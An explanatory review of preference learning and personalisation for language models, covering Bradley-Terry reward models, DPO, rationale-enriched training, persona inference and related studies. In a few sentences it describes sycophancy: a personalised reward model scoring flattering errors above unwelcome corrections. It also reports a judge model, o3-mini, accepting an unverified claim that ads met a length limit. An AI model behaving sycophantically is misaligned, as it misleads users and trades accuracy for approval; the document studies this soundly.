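# Learning why users prefer a response, and using the reasons to personalise language models

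## What a preference label records and what it leaves out

Developers turn language models into assistants partly by training them on people's judgements. Usually, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The prompt and its two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, are called a preference pair, and the mark is the preference label. The label is easy to give, but it doesn't record why the person preferred that response. Researchers have tried to get the reasons by asking people for them, having a model write them, or inferring them from a person's earlier choices. They hope to learn more from each comparison and to suit individual users, who often want different answers to the same question.

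### How preference training works

A language model that has only been pretrained on a very large body of text continues whatever text it is given. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplied the right name and then kept generating text about state governors, executive orders and calendar trivia.

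To turn such a model into an assistant, developers train it on sample questions with good answers until it answers questions instead of continuing the text. They then collect preference pairs and use them to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for responses that people are more likely to prefer. Finally, the language model writes many new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring text more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set this pattern in 2022, used roughly 10,000 sample answers, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. In 2026 the preference stage is one of several, and training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, uses a growing share of the computing. According to Lambert, preference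 training is now left largely with style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

The labels come from paid annotators, chatbot users, or other models. Some pairs are labelled without anyone comparing the responses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how, for 125,000 of the pairs used to train OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the developers took the chosen response from a large model and the rejected one from a small model of the same family. When people do compare responses, developers usually discard some of the information they collect. Anthropic's early interface let annotators rate how strongly they preferred one response on an eight-point scale and add notes, but the reward model was trained only on which response they preferred. Meta used the strength of preference in training Llama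 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after the gains shrank.

To get from labels to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to that prompt. The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 2.2 for $y_1$ gives 90%, and a lead of 4.6 gives 99%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. Fitting the reward model means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over all the pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and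 $y_r$ the rejected one. A pair adds most to this average when the model scores the rejected response far above the chosen one.

The reinforcement learning step then pushes the language model towards high scores, with a penalty for drifting from where it started. The best possible result of that trade-off has a simple form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

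Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the trained model writes $y$ in answer to $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the starting model, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. A reward gap between two responses multiplies the odds the starting model gave one over the other.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, ran this relation backwards. If a reward determines a model, then a model implies a reward, and developers can train the language model on the preference pairs directly. Their method, DPO for short, minimises

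$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\theta$ its adjustable parameters, $D$ the collection of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over them. Each term of the form $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ does the work of a reward: it grows as the model becomes likelier to write that response than it was at the start. DPO dispenses with the separate reward model, but it keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption and learns from the same bare labels.

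### Two users and one score

Nothing in either formula refers to the person who chose. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, illustrate the consequence with two users, one who prefers a formal response and one who prefers a casual response to the same prompt. Suppose that user A picks the formal answer 90% of the time, that user B picks the casual one 90% of the time, and that each supplies half of the labels. A pooled model, fitted to everyone's preferences together with no information about the individual, then meets a formal answer that wins

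$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$$

of its comparisons. The score gap that fits a probability of 50% is zero. By the relation above, a zero gap leaves the odds between the two responses exactly where the starting model had them, however many labels the developers collect. Two separate scores, by contrast, would have a gap of 2.2 in favour of formality for A and 2.2 against it for B.

The pooled model correctly predicts how often the population prefers each response, but it predicts either user's choice no better than chance. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that comparison data encode only the probability that one response beats another for a given prompt, and that Bradley-Terry training recovers this probability whenever some set of scores can express it. A set of scores can express it here, so the poor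 predictions for each user are not a failure of fit.

An uneven split is worse for the minority. If four-fifths of the labels come from people like A, the formal answer wins 74% of the time, the gap is about 1.05 in its favour, and training moves the model towards formality for everyone, including B. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an imagined example with higher stakes. A college-admissions chatbot learns from customers who are mostly well off and who prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and badly hurts the few who depend on it. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that shaped the labels but never reaches the reward model, such as a customer's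 income. They prove that, given enough comparisons of randomly drawn pairs, a pooled model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average rate of winning against the alternatives. In their model, each preference counts as one win, however strong the need behind it.

The 50% in the two-user case is also ambiguous. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that anonymous forced choices cannot separate three situations that all produce it. Everyone might choose at random, half the people might always want one response and half the other, or nobody might have a preference while the interface makes them pick. The sensible reactions are, respectively, to treat the disagreement as noise, to personalise, and to ask a further question. An option to abstain reveals the hidden ties, and collecting two labels from the same person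 on the same pair would also help. In the two-user case, two labels drawn at random from the pool disagree 50% of the time, but two labels from one person disagree only 18% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues show that this kind of gap exactly measures the lasting difference between people. They checked the result only on synthetic data, and it assumes that repeated answers are independent. People who remember their first answer will tend to repeat it, which would make a split look more durable than it is.

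Existing datasets rarely allow such checks. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) mentions a dataset from January 2024 in which 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, fewer than three each on average. A measured split would not describe the groups behind it either. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise labels alone cannot identify the types of annotator in a mixed population, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses.

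### One label, many reasons

If the developers know which labels are A's, they can fit a score for A alone, and it will correctly favour the formal answer. They still won't know how to answer A's next prompt, because real responses differ in several ways at once and a label doesn't record which difference led A to choose one.

Say the formal answer was also longer and also cited a source, while the casual one was short and cited nothing. A might have chosen for tone, for length or for content. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, make the point with length alone: people may favour a longer answer in one case because it is complete and a shorter one in another because it is concise. The ambiguity has a simple algebraic form if A's score is a weighted sum of attributes, meaning nameable properties of a response. Give the formal answer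 one point more than the casual one on formality, on length and on sourcing. The score gap is then

$$w_{\text{formal}} + w_{\text{length}} + w_{\text{source}}$$

where each $w$ is the weight that A puts on that attribute. A's 90% rate fixes the sum at 2.2 and leaves the separate weights open. All of it could sit on formality, or all on sourcing. A could even dislike length, with a weight of −1, and make up for it with 3.2 on formality.

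A different pair would distinguish these possibilities, such as a formal answer that is short and unsourced against a casual one that is long and sourced. A would pick the formal answer 90% of the time if all the weight were on formality, but 10% of the time if it were all on sourcing. A sentence from A about the first comparison, such as "I could forward this to a client without rewriting it", would have already pointed to formality. Without that explanation, the developers need enough varied pairs to separate the weights, and most users supply only a handful.

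Some possible explanations for a preference label, such as a habit of picking the familiar format, are hardly reasons. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), Bradley-Terry scores can represent such a habit just as well as a considered judgement, so a good fit to the labels does not show that they record what people want on reflection.

### Forms a reason can take, and where it enters

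Researchers write down or compute the missing reason in several forms. For user A they might look like this:

| Form | What it is | Example for user A |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | An explanation of why one response beat another | "The formal version could go to a client unchanged." |
| Persona | A short description of a kind of user who would choose this way | A professional who drafts letters for other people |
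| Attribute weights | Numbers for how much each property counts | Formality 2.2, length 0, sourcing 0 |
| User profile | A stored description of this particular user | Works at a law firm; usually picks formal drafts |
| Written critique | Comments on a single response, with what to keep or change | "Accurate, but the greeting is too chatty for a client." |

A profile may hold stated preferences, which people express directly, or revealed preferences, which are inferred from their choices or ratings. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that mixes the two. An imaginary user with a business degree complains that an explanation of quantum computing is too theoretical, then picks practical tips over cultural history for a trip to Japan, and specific techniques over Aristotle for a question on public speaking. The system infers that the user prefers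 practical, accessible explanations. When the user asks about blockchain, it ranks an explanation that compares blockchain to a shared notebook above one that describes cryptographic hashing.

The reason for a preference can be used at four points. Developers can include it in the training data, as Just and colleagues do when they train a model to produce the rationale for a choice as well as to favour the chosen response. They can give it to the reward model, making a personalised reward model whose score depends on the user as well as on the prompt and response, so A and B no longer cancel out. They can put a profile or persona in the prompt when the user asks a question, which requires no retraining. Finally, the model can use the reason in its chain of thought, the working that many current models write out before they answer, to consider what this user probably needs and plan accordingly.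 This is called personalised reasoning, and it can change the answer's conclusion as well as its tone.

### What would count as success

Researchers often get the many comparisons they need from a judge model, a language model that compares or grades responses in place of a person. Lambert reproduces a widely used set of instructions telling the judge to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore the order and length of the responses, and write a short explanation before declaring a winner or a tie. Researchers usually summarise the results as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which one system's response beats another's. Just and colleagues, for example, report win rates against the model they had before preference training.

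A win rate depends on who judges. If users A and B each judge half the comparisons, a system that always writes formally beats one that always writes casually 50% of the time. A system that gives each user the style they favour wins 90% of the time against one that gives each user the other style. A judge model without information about the user cannot detect this difference, so tests of personalisation need either the actual users or a judge with information about them.

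Even a high win rate doesn't make clear which of three claims it supports: that a reason predicts the person's choices, that it is the reason the person actually had, or that acting on it benefits the person. Each can be true without the others.

Prediction is the easiest to test. Researchers hold back some of A's comparisons and check whether the inferred reason raises accuracy above the pooled model's 50%. The highest accuracy they can expect is 90%, because A chooses against their usual preference one time in ten.

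Reaching that ceiling would not show that the reason is A's own. A might keep choosing formal answers because A works at a law firm, or because A reads English as a second language and finds slang hard. These explanations predict different choices when an answer is full of long Latinate words, which the lawyer may like and the language learner will not. Telling them apart requires asking A or showing A a pair of answers designed for that purpose.

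Even a user's true reason for preferring a response is not always one a model should act on. Some people choose the response that agrees with them, and would say so if asked. A model that learns to please them this way is sycophantic, meaning it agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy. A personalised reward model that correctly learns such a user's taste will give a flattering error a higher score than an unwelcome correction.

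## Adding a written reason to each preference pair

The simplest way to supply a missing reason is to add a rationale to each preference pair, such as "the first answer keeps to the format the user asked for". In July 2024, Just and colleagues proposed rationale-enriched DPO, a method for training on these annotated pairs, which they have since revised. Language models wrote all the rationales in their experiments, so the results are also evidence of how much a model can infer about why someone else made a choice.

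### Learning the choice and the reason together

Let $S$ stand for a prompt with its two responses, $C$ for the preference label and $R$ for the rationale. The probability of seeing both the choice and the reason splits into two factors:

$$p(C, R \mid S) = p(C \mid S)\; p(R \mid C, S)$$

DPO already models the first factor, the probability of the choice. The second is the probability of the rationale once the choice is known, and a language model can supply it, because language models assign probabilities to text. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, and Just and colleagues put a weight $\gamma$ on the second part:

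$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(R \mid x,\, y_c \succ y_r)\big]$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives plain DPO, and $\gamma = 1$ gives the factorisation unchanged. Just and colleagues used $\gamma = 2$ for their main results. Both terms train the same model, so learning to explain choices also changes how it answers prompts. After training, it answers directly, without writing a rationale first.

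The weight matters because a choice is one event and a rationale is many. Take a pair at the very start of training, when the model still equals its starting version. Both log-ratios in the DPO term are zero, so that term is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.69$. Suppose the rationale has 60 tokens (the words and word pieces that a model writes one at a time) and that the model gives each a probability of one half. The log-probability of the whole rationale is a sum over its tokens, so with $\gamma = 2$ the second term is

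$$2 \times 60 \times 0.69 = 83.2$$

and the choice accounts for less than 1% of the total. The pull on individual tokens is just as lopsided. If DPO's $\beta$ is 0.1, a common setting, the first term pushes up the log-probability of each token in the chosen response with a weight of $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. The second pushes up each token of the rationale with a weight of 2, which is 40 times as much. A developer who averages over the rationale's tokens instead of summing them cuts that weight to 0.033, and the two terms then pull about equally hard.

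Just and colleagues varied $\gamma$ from 1 to 10 and found little effect. With general rationales, their main model beat its plain-DPO counterpart in 55% to 62% of comparisons, with no trend as $\gamma$ increased. The rationale term may already dominate at $\gamma = 1$, which would explain this result. If so, the method is closer to ordinary training on explanations, with some preference learning added, than the formula suggests.

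### What the rationales changed

The experiments used two public collections of preference pairs, Orca and UltraFeedback, with up to 12,000 training pairs and 512 test prompts from each. The main model was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, which also wrote its own rationales. Just and colleagues first fine-tuned it on the chosen responses, then trained it further with or without rationales. GPT-4o judged the answers.

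On Orca, plain DPO needed about 9,000 pairs to beat the fine-tuned base model 60% of the time. With rationales, the model reached the same win rate with 3,000 pairs and eventually passed 66%. In direct comparisons, the rationale-trained model beat the DPO model more than 60% of the time on both datasets. Rationales reduce the number of labelled pairs needed, but each pair includes extra text that a model has to generate and then train on.

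The two methods also produced answers of very different lengths:

| Training data | Average answer length, DPO | Average answer length, with rationales | TriviaQA, DPO | TriviaQA, with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 2,021 | 364 | 34.9% | 35.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 2,066 | 1,299 | 31.5% | 33.1% |

TriviaQA is a set of general-knowledge questions, scored here by exact match. The gains on it are small, so rationales did little for factual accuracy. The large change in length complicates the win rates, because GPT-4o was asked which response was "more helpful, harmless, and concise", which favours a model whose answers are a fifth as long. The model may also have learned brevity directly from the rationales, several of which criticise the losing answer for unnecessary detail. In Orca the chosen responses are already shorter than the rejected ones, at 784 characters against 978 on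 average, yet the model trained with DPO on the bare labels still produced long answers. Length does not explain all of the improvement, because rationales still improved on DPO for both models tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with a score that corrects for length.

Just and colleagues also compared general rationales, which give a high-level reason, with detailed ones that point to particular parts of a response. Training with either kind beat DPO, but the general rationales worked with fewer pairs. The researchers attribute this to phrases about clarity or directness recurring across many pairs, which lets the model reuse what it learns from them. Detailed rationales did not help Zephyr-7B, one of the three models in the $\gamma$ tests. It won between 48% and 51% of the time against DPO.

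Training on bad rationales was worse than training on none. When Just and colleagues shuffled the detailed rationales, so that each pair carried an explanation of some other pair, the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons against the one trained on the correct rationales and lost 99%. Plain DPO, which uses no rationales, wins about 40%. When they rewrote the general rationales to mean the opposite, the model won 10% and lost 87%. These tests show that a rationale has to fit the pair, but not that it has to be the annotator's own.

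### The generalisation theorem

Just and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for why rationales save data. It concerns the average gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. The argument uses mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. It also uses entropy, written $H(A)$, which is the uncertainty about $A$ to begin with. With $n$ training pairs, and $s$ limiting how widely the loss varies, the bounds are

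$$\text{with rationales:}\quad \text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n}\big(I(\theta;C) + \delta + \eta\big)}$$

$$\text{without:}\quad \text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n}\big(I(\theta;C) + I(\theta;S \mid C)\big)}$$

The term $I(\theta;C)$ measures what the trained model has learned about the choices, and it should be similar in both cases. The term $I(\theta;S \mid C)$ measures everything else the model has learned from the prompts and responses, including accidental patterns. Rationales improve the bound if $\delta + \eta$ is smaller than $I(\theta;S \mid C)$. Because $n$ is in the denominator, cutting the bracket to a third has the same effect on the bound as tripling the data.

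The two small quantities, $\eta$ and $\delta$, come from the theorem's conditions. The first condition is that $H(R \mid C) \le \eta$, which means little about the rationale remains uncertain once the choice is known. The second is that the model learns at most $\delta$ from the prompts and responses beyond what the choices and rationales contain. Just and colleagues only partly justify the second condition, since whether it holds depends on the training algorithm.

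Actual rationales are unlikely to meet the first condition. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information. The 60-token rationale in the example above carries 60 bits even for a model that has already seen the pair and the choice, so $\eta$ would be large. In a supporting analysis, Just and colleagues avoid this by reducing the rationale to a binary variable for which response it supports. But then it can provide no more information about the choice than the label does. For a choice that someone makes 90% of the time, each provides at most 0.47 bits. The bound is tightest when the rationale adds almost nothing to the label, but the purpose of collecting reasons was to learn something that the label leaves out.

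The theorem also cannot explain why learning to write reversed rationales made the language model much worse in the experiment. An explanation that always argues for the losing response is perfectly informative in the theorem's sense, because a reader could identify the preferred response by reversing its conclusion, but a model that learns to write such explanations does not reverse them.

### Using a reason to find the cause of a choice

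In rationale-enriched DPO, the model's preference need not depend on the reason it has learned to give. The model could learn to write "this answer is more formal" and still favour answers for being long. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents ReCouPLe, a method that makes the preference depend on the reason. ReCouPLe is for robots and compares recorded movements instead of written answers.

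Their example is a robot arm that should pick up a box big enough for toys. In every training comparison the large box is red and the small box is blue, and the annotator always prefers the large one. A reward model can fit all the labels using only colour, but it then scores a small red box above a large blue one. The same ambiguity arose with user A's formal answer, which was also long and sourced. If the score gap of 2.2 comes entirely from colour, swapping the colours changes it to −2.2. If half comes from size and half from colour, the swap reduces it to zero. A short reason, "because it picks up the large box", would resolve the ambiguity if the model could be made to use it.

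ReCouPLe represents each movement as a vector $\phi$, which the model learns. A fixed language model turns the task description into another vector, $\xi$, and the stated reason into a third, $\psi$. The score of a movement is the inner product $\phi \cdot \xi$. The method then splits $\phi$ into a part that lies along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

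so that the score splits as well, into $r_\parallel = \phi_\parallel \cdot \xi$ and $r_\perp = \phi_\perp \cdot \xi$. Training fits the Bradley-Terry model to $r_\parallel$ alone, so the part of the score that matches the reason has to explain the choice. In the stricter version of the method, a further penalty on the squared difference between the two movements' $r_\perp$ keeps everything else from favouring either one. A looser version only asks the reason's part to make the bigger difference, which Hwang and colleagues recommend when many reasons could explain the choices. Both versions also limit the share of the score that the reason's part can take up, to leave room for other things that matter to the task.

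A model cannot learn what size looks like from the word "large" alone, and an encoder could in principle still place redness along the "large" direction. The experiment makes this harder by varying the colour of the larger cube across the simulated tasks. During training, it is always red in picking and pulling and always blue in placing and pushing. If all four tasks share a reason, size is consistent with it in every task, but no single colour is.

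Hwang and colleagues compared ReCouPLe with a model trained without reasons and with one that learned to predict the reasons as an extra task. They report that ReCouPLe ranked unseen pairs up to 1.5 times as accurately when such accidental patterns changed, and that robots trained on its scores performed up to twice as well in new tasks. The comparisons were synthetic. The researchers trained one set of robot controllers to handle the larger cube and another to handle the smaller, then paired their movements, so every stated reason was true. A person might give a wrong reason, or invent one afterwards, and the strict version would then attribute the whole preference to the wrong feature.

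A smaller robot experiment did use human reasons. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons of routes through a simulated off-road course. Annotators marked the better route and ticked tags such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward model learned to predict the tags as well as the choices. The researchers also tried a standard remedy for overfitting, regularisation, which here meant penalising scores that were very large or changed abruptly along a route. Three annotators who did not know which system was which then compared the results. With the learned reward at the heavier of two weights, the outcomes were:

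| Reward model trained on | Reached the goal safely | Preferred by annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices, with regularisation | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with regularisation | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons to bare choices helped a lot, but a generic penalty with no human input helped more, and adding reasons to the penalty improved neither measure. At the lighter weight, the annotators' preferences followed the same pattern, although the combination reached the goal most often. With so few comparisons, the model probably overfits badly when it learns from choices alone, so almost anything that limits overfitting will look good. An experiment that compares rationales only with plain preference training, as Just and colleagues' main tests do, cannot show whether the reasons help because of their content or because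 they limit overfitting.

### What a model can add by explaining someone else's choice

Human reasons are expensive, so most large collections of rationales come from a model that sees the pair and the label and writes an explanation. The central objection is that this adds no evidence about the person. Let $K$ be the person's actual reason. If the writer sees only the pair $S$ and the choice $C$, then

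$$p(R \mid S, C, K) = p(R \mid S, C)$$

and so, for anyone who already has the pair and the label, the rationale contains no further information about $K$. Two people who pick the same response for different reasons get explanations drawn from the same distribution. The same limit applies to a persona that a model infers from a single pair.

Suppose 70% of the people who choose a formal, well-sourced answer do so for its tone, and 30% for its sources. A writer that knows these rates and gives the most likely reason will write about tone every time. It will be right about 70% of these people, but its text won't show which people it got wrong. Asking each person would identify them, provided everyone answered truthfully.

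Machine-written rationales can still be useful despite this objection, because they can supply the common reasons for a preference. A bare label doesn't show whether someone chose a response for its tone, length, sourcing or number of commas. A model trained on a wide range of text can rule out unlikely reasons such as the commas, and a learner that starts from its explanation needs fewer comparisons to rule them out. *RationalRewards* (2026) describes this effect in image generation. A large model wrote explanations for about 80,000 existing preference pairs, which had only labels or rankings, and a reward model learned from those explanations. The training set was 10 to 20 times smaller, which the researchers credit to the large model's existing knowledge. About 72% of the explanations passed a consistency check, which can catch explanations that don't support the recorded choice, but not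 plausible reasons that the person never had.

In Just and colleagues' main experiments, the writer had no such advantage, because the model learned from explanations it had written itself. Explanations from two other small models worked about as well. Most likely, the training turned judgements the model could already make into text that shaped its answers. That can make the assistant better for the average user. It also means that the writer's own standards enter the training data in a second way. If the writer tends to praise brevity, its explanations will give the wrong reasons for the choices of users who like long answers.

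In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how closely models' reasons match people's. They took pairs that expert annotators had explained in detail and split each explanation into separate points. They then asked 19 models to judge the same pairs and give five reasons for each, and counted the share of the human points that each model's list matched. Even the best models matched only about 40%. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini picked the preferred response about equally often, but the share of human points that o3-mini matched was almost half as high.

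One of their examples concerns advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human annotator preferred the second response because the first left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the limit. The annotator also noted that the second response missed part of the brief. The o3-mini model chose the second response too, but for its emoji, clear labels and heading, which stated that the ads were under 100 characters, and it did not check whether this was true.

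The 40% figure shows that a correct choice is weak evidence of a shared reason. Wang and colleagues warn that preference data written by models can carry the same mismatch into training. The figure doesn't directly estimate how often machine-written rationales are wrong, because these models had to pick the preferred response themselves, whereas a model writing a rationale is given the preferred response.

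### What people's own reasons add, and what they cost

Wang and colleagues also trained a judge model on the human explanations. It earned a reward only when it picked the right response, and earned more for listing more of the annotator's points and putting them earlier. This raised its match with human reasons from 25% to 37%, while training on choices alone lowered it. The judge also chose better than one trained on choices alone, scoring 3% and 7% higher on two benchmarks. The human reasons therefore added useful information to the labels, at least when the annotators were experts and the aim was a single standard of quality.

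For personalisation, it matters more whether reasons reveal differences between people. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, studied this using mobile app screens generated by language models. Twenty people each judged the same 600 pairs of screens. Any two of them agreed on 62% of pairs on average, compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers then asked the participants to explain their choices on the 106 most contested pairs, which had split the group 10–10 or 11–9. Thirteen did so, giving 1,378 rationales in total.

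The reasons showed two kinds of disagreement. Sometimes people focused on the same feature but wanted opposite versions of it. For example, the group split between a light and a dark design for a screen about upgrading an app. At other times they cared about different features. Two participants liked screens with plenty of images, but one mostly wrote about whether the text was readable and the other about whether the screen looked polished. Another two agreed on images and polish, but one wanted simple screens and the other wanted complete ones.

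These differences persisted from one screen to the next. Peng and colleagues scored each participant on four themes, then repeatedly split the prompts in half at random and compared the scores from the two halves. The correlation was 0.92 for readability against polish and 0.84 for simplicity against completeness. It was lower for imagery (0.68) and for light against dark (0.53), two themes that fewer people mentioned often enough to score. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers built their list of terms from all the rationales, including those used in the test. The figures also measure only how consistently people explain themselves, and someone can repeat an explanation that has little to do with their choices. Still, a writer model that saw only the labels could not have produced these differences between two people who had clicked on the same screen.

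When participants wrote their reasons, they kept 92.7% of their original choices and changed about 100. Writing a reason may have prompted some of them to look more carefully. But they could see their earlier answers, which encourages people to stick with them, and there was no comparison group of people who reviewed their choices without giving reasons.

The reasons took much longer to collect than the choices. Each person spent 2.5 to 4 hours on the 600 comparisons, or 15 to 24 seconds per pair, and 3.5 to 5 hours on the 106 rationales, or about two to three minutes each. At the study's pay of $15.55 an hour, a choice cost 6 to 10 cents and a rationale 51 to 73 cents. Contested pairs are probably harder to explain than ordinary ones, so these figures may overstate the usual difference. Wang and colleagues point out that some annotation projects already ask for written reasons as a check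 on quality, so their only extra cost would be putting the reasons in a consistent format.

In an hour, a person can therefore make either 150 to 240 choices or 21 to 30 explained ones. Peng and colleagues ended up building their personalised system on choices. It asks a new user to compare eight pairs of screens, then predicts the user's taste from earlier participants who answered similarly. In a trial with 12 new users, screens selected by this system won 60% of their comparisons, against 51% for screens that a model selected using the user's own written description of their tastes. Most of the system's accuracy came from the earlier participants' 12,000 judgements, since in offline tests it was right 61.1% of the time before a new user had answered anything and 62.1% after eight answers. The users had also written their descriptions in general terms, before seeing any of the screens,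 and had not explained particular choices. So the trial doesn't show that eight choices are more informative than a written explanation.

Whether a written reason is worth seven or eight extra choices depends on what the developers already know. If they have narrowed user A's reasons to formality or sourcing, one more well-chosen pair will nearly settle which one it is, in under half a minute. If A cares about something the developers never thought to vary, they could collect hundreds of choices without discovering it.

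## Inferring what kind of person would prefer each response

A persona describes a kind of person who would prefer a given response. Developers can reuse a persona with other prompts, unlike a rationale, which explains one choice. They can also write personas for both the preferred and the rejected response. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about taking brownies to a cake sale. Most people prefer a direct answer to one that also covers how to package the brownies. Ordinary preference training treats the rejected answer as worse, although a practical person might well want it.

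### Reasoning backwards from a choice

Balepur and colleagues call their approach abductive. Abduction, a term they take from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, is reasoning from an outcome to something that would explain it. Someone who sees a wet pavement and concludes that it rained is reasoning this way, and may be wrong, because a street-cleaning lorry would explain the water just as well. In persona inference, the outcome is a preference for one response and the explanation is a person:

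$$\text{PI}(x, y_1, y_2) \rightarrow P_1$$

A language model reads the prompt $x$ and two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, then writes $P_1$, a description of someone who would prefer $y_1$. Entering the chosen response as $y_1$ produces a chosen persona, and swapping the two responses produces a rejected persona. The model is first given five handwritten examples. It is instructed to describe high-level characteristics in one short sentence, without copying details from the responses.

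Persona inference describes who could prefer a response, rather than why a particular annotator did. Several explanations usually fit. If someone asks what to eat tonight and prefers "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak", they may be vegetarian, or they may just like short or enthusiastic replies. Persona inference produces one of these explanations, while *From Weights to Words* (2026) uses a later prompt to get several by telling the model to imagine a large, diverse group and list distinct reasons for choosing each option. *EpiPersona* (2026) represents the inferred persona as a learned vector instead of a sentence, so training can adjust it directly, but nobody can read it to check whether it makes sense.

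### Whether the personas explain the choices

Balepur and colleagues tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on 300 preference pairs from each of four datasets. The datasets contained advice questions (BeaverTails), Reddit questions with answers ranked by upvotes, conversations with an Anthropic assistant, and memory aids for learning vocabulary. They kept only the BeaverTails answers labelled safe and the Reddit answers with at least ten upvotes, because the persona for a harmful answer tends to describe someone who enjoys misleading people.

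GPT-4o read each persona and picked the response that such a person would prefer. The persona counted as accurate if GPT-4o picked the intended response. Personas from Llama 3.1 405B, the best open model, were accurate 91% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Its personas for rejected responses were only about six percentage points less accurate than those for chosen responses. GPT-4o's judgements matched those of three doctoral students in 90% of 100 sampled cases, though two of the students co-wrote the paper. Accuracy was lowest for the memory aids, and Balepur and colleagues suggest that in specialised areas like this it may be better to ask people for their reasons.

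The 91% result is less impressive than it sounds, because a persona only has to tell two responses apart. "Prefers concise answers" passes whenever the intended response is clearly shorter, even if nobody chose it for its length. Three doctoral students therefore also rated 80 of the BeaverTails personas. They found chosen and rejected personas similarly plausible and rarely harmful, and thought the rejected ones would describe slightly fewer people. This fits the idea that rejected responses suit a real minority, but the students were guessing how common each taste is, and their guesses agreed only moderately.

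The personas also summarise a dataset. In BeaverTails, words such as "meticulous" appear mostly in chosen personas and "concise" mostly in rejected ones. The chosen responses average 104 tokens and the rejected ones 80, so the annotators probably favoured longer answers.

### Training a model to follow a persona

Persona tailoring works in the opposite direction. A model receives a prompt and a persona, and writes a response to suit both. Llama 405B wrote the personas, and the much smaller Llama 8B learned from them. Balepur and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on chosen responses, then applied DPO with the chosen persona added to the prompt in the loss. They needed little data, from 328 pairs for the memory aids to 2,449 for BeaverTails.

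Such a model is hard to test because a persona inferred from a test pair can give away the preferred answer. For a question about hacking someone's identity, the persona described a security-conscious user who wants advice on protecting themselves, which reveals what the chosen response says. The researchers therefore also tested the model with the persona from the most similar training question.

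Another judge model, Prometheus, compared the tailored model's answers with those of a baseline, once for personalisation and once for general quality. To combine the two results, Balepur and colleagues leave out ties and calculate the share of the remaining comparisons that the tailored model won, $p$ for personalisation and $q$ for quality. Their measure is the average lead over an even split:

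$$\Delta PQ = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{p - 0.5}{0.5} + \frac{q - 0.5}{0.5}\right)$$

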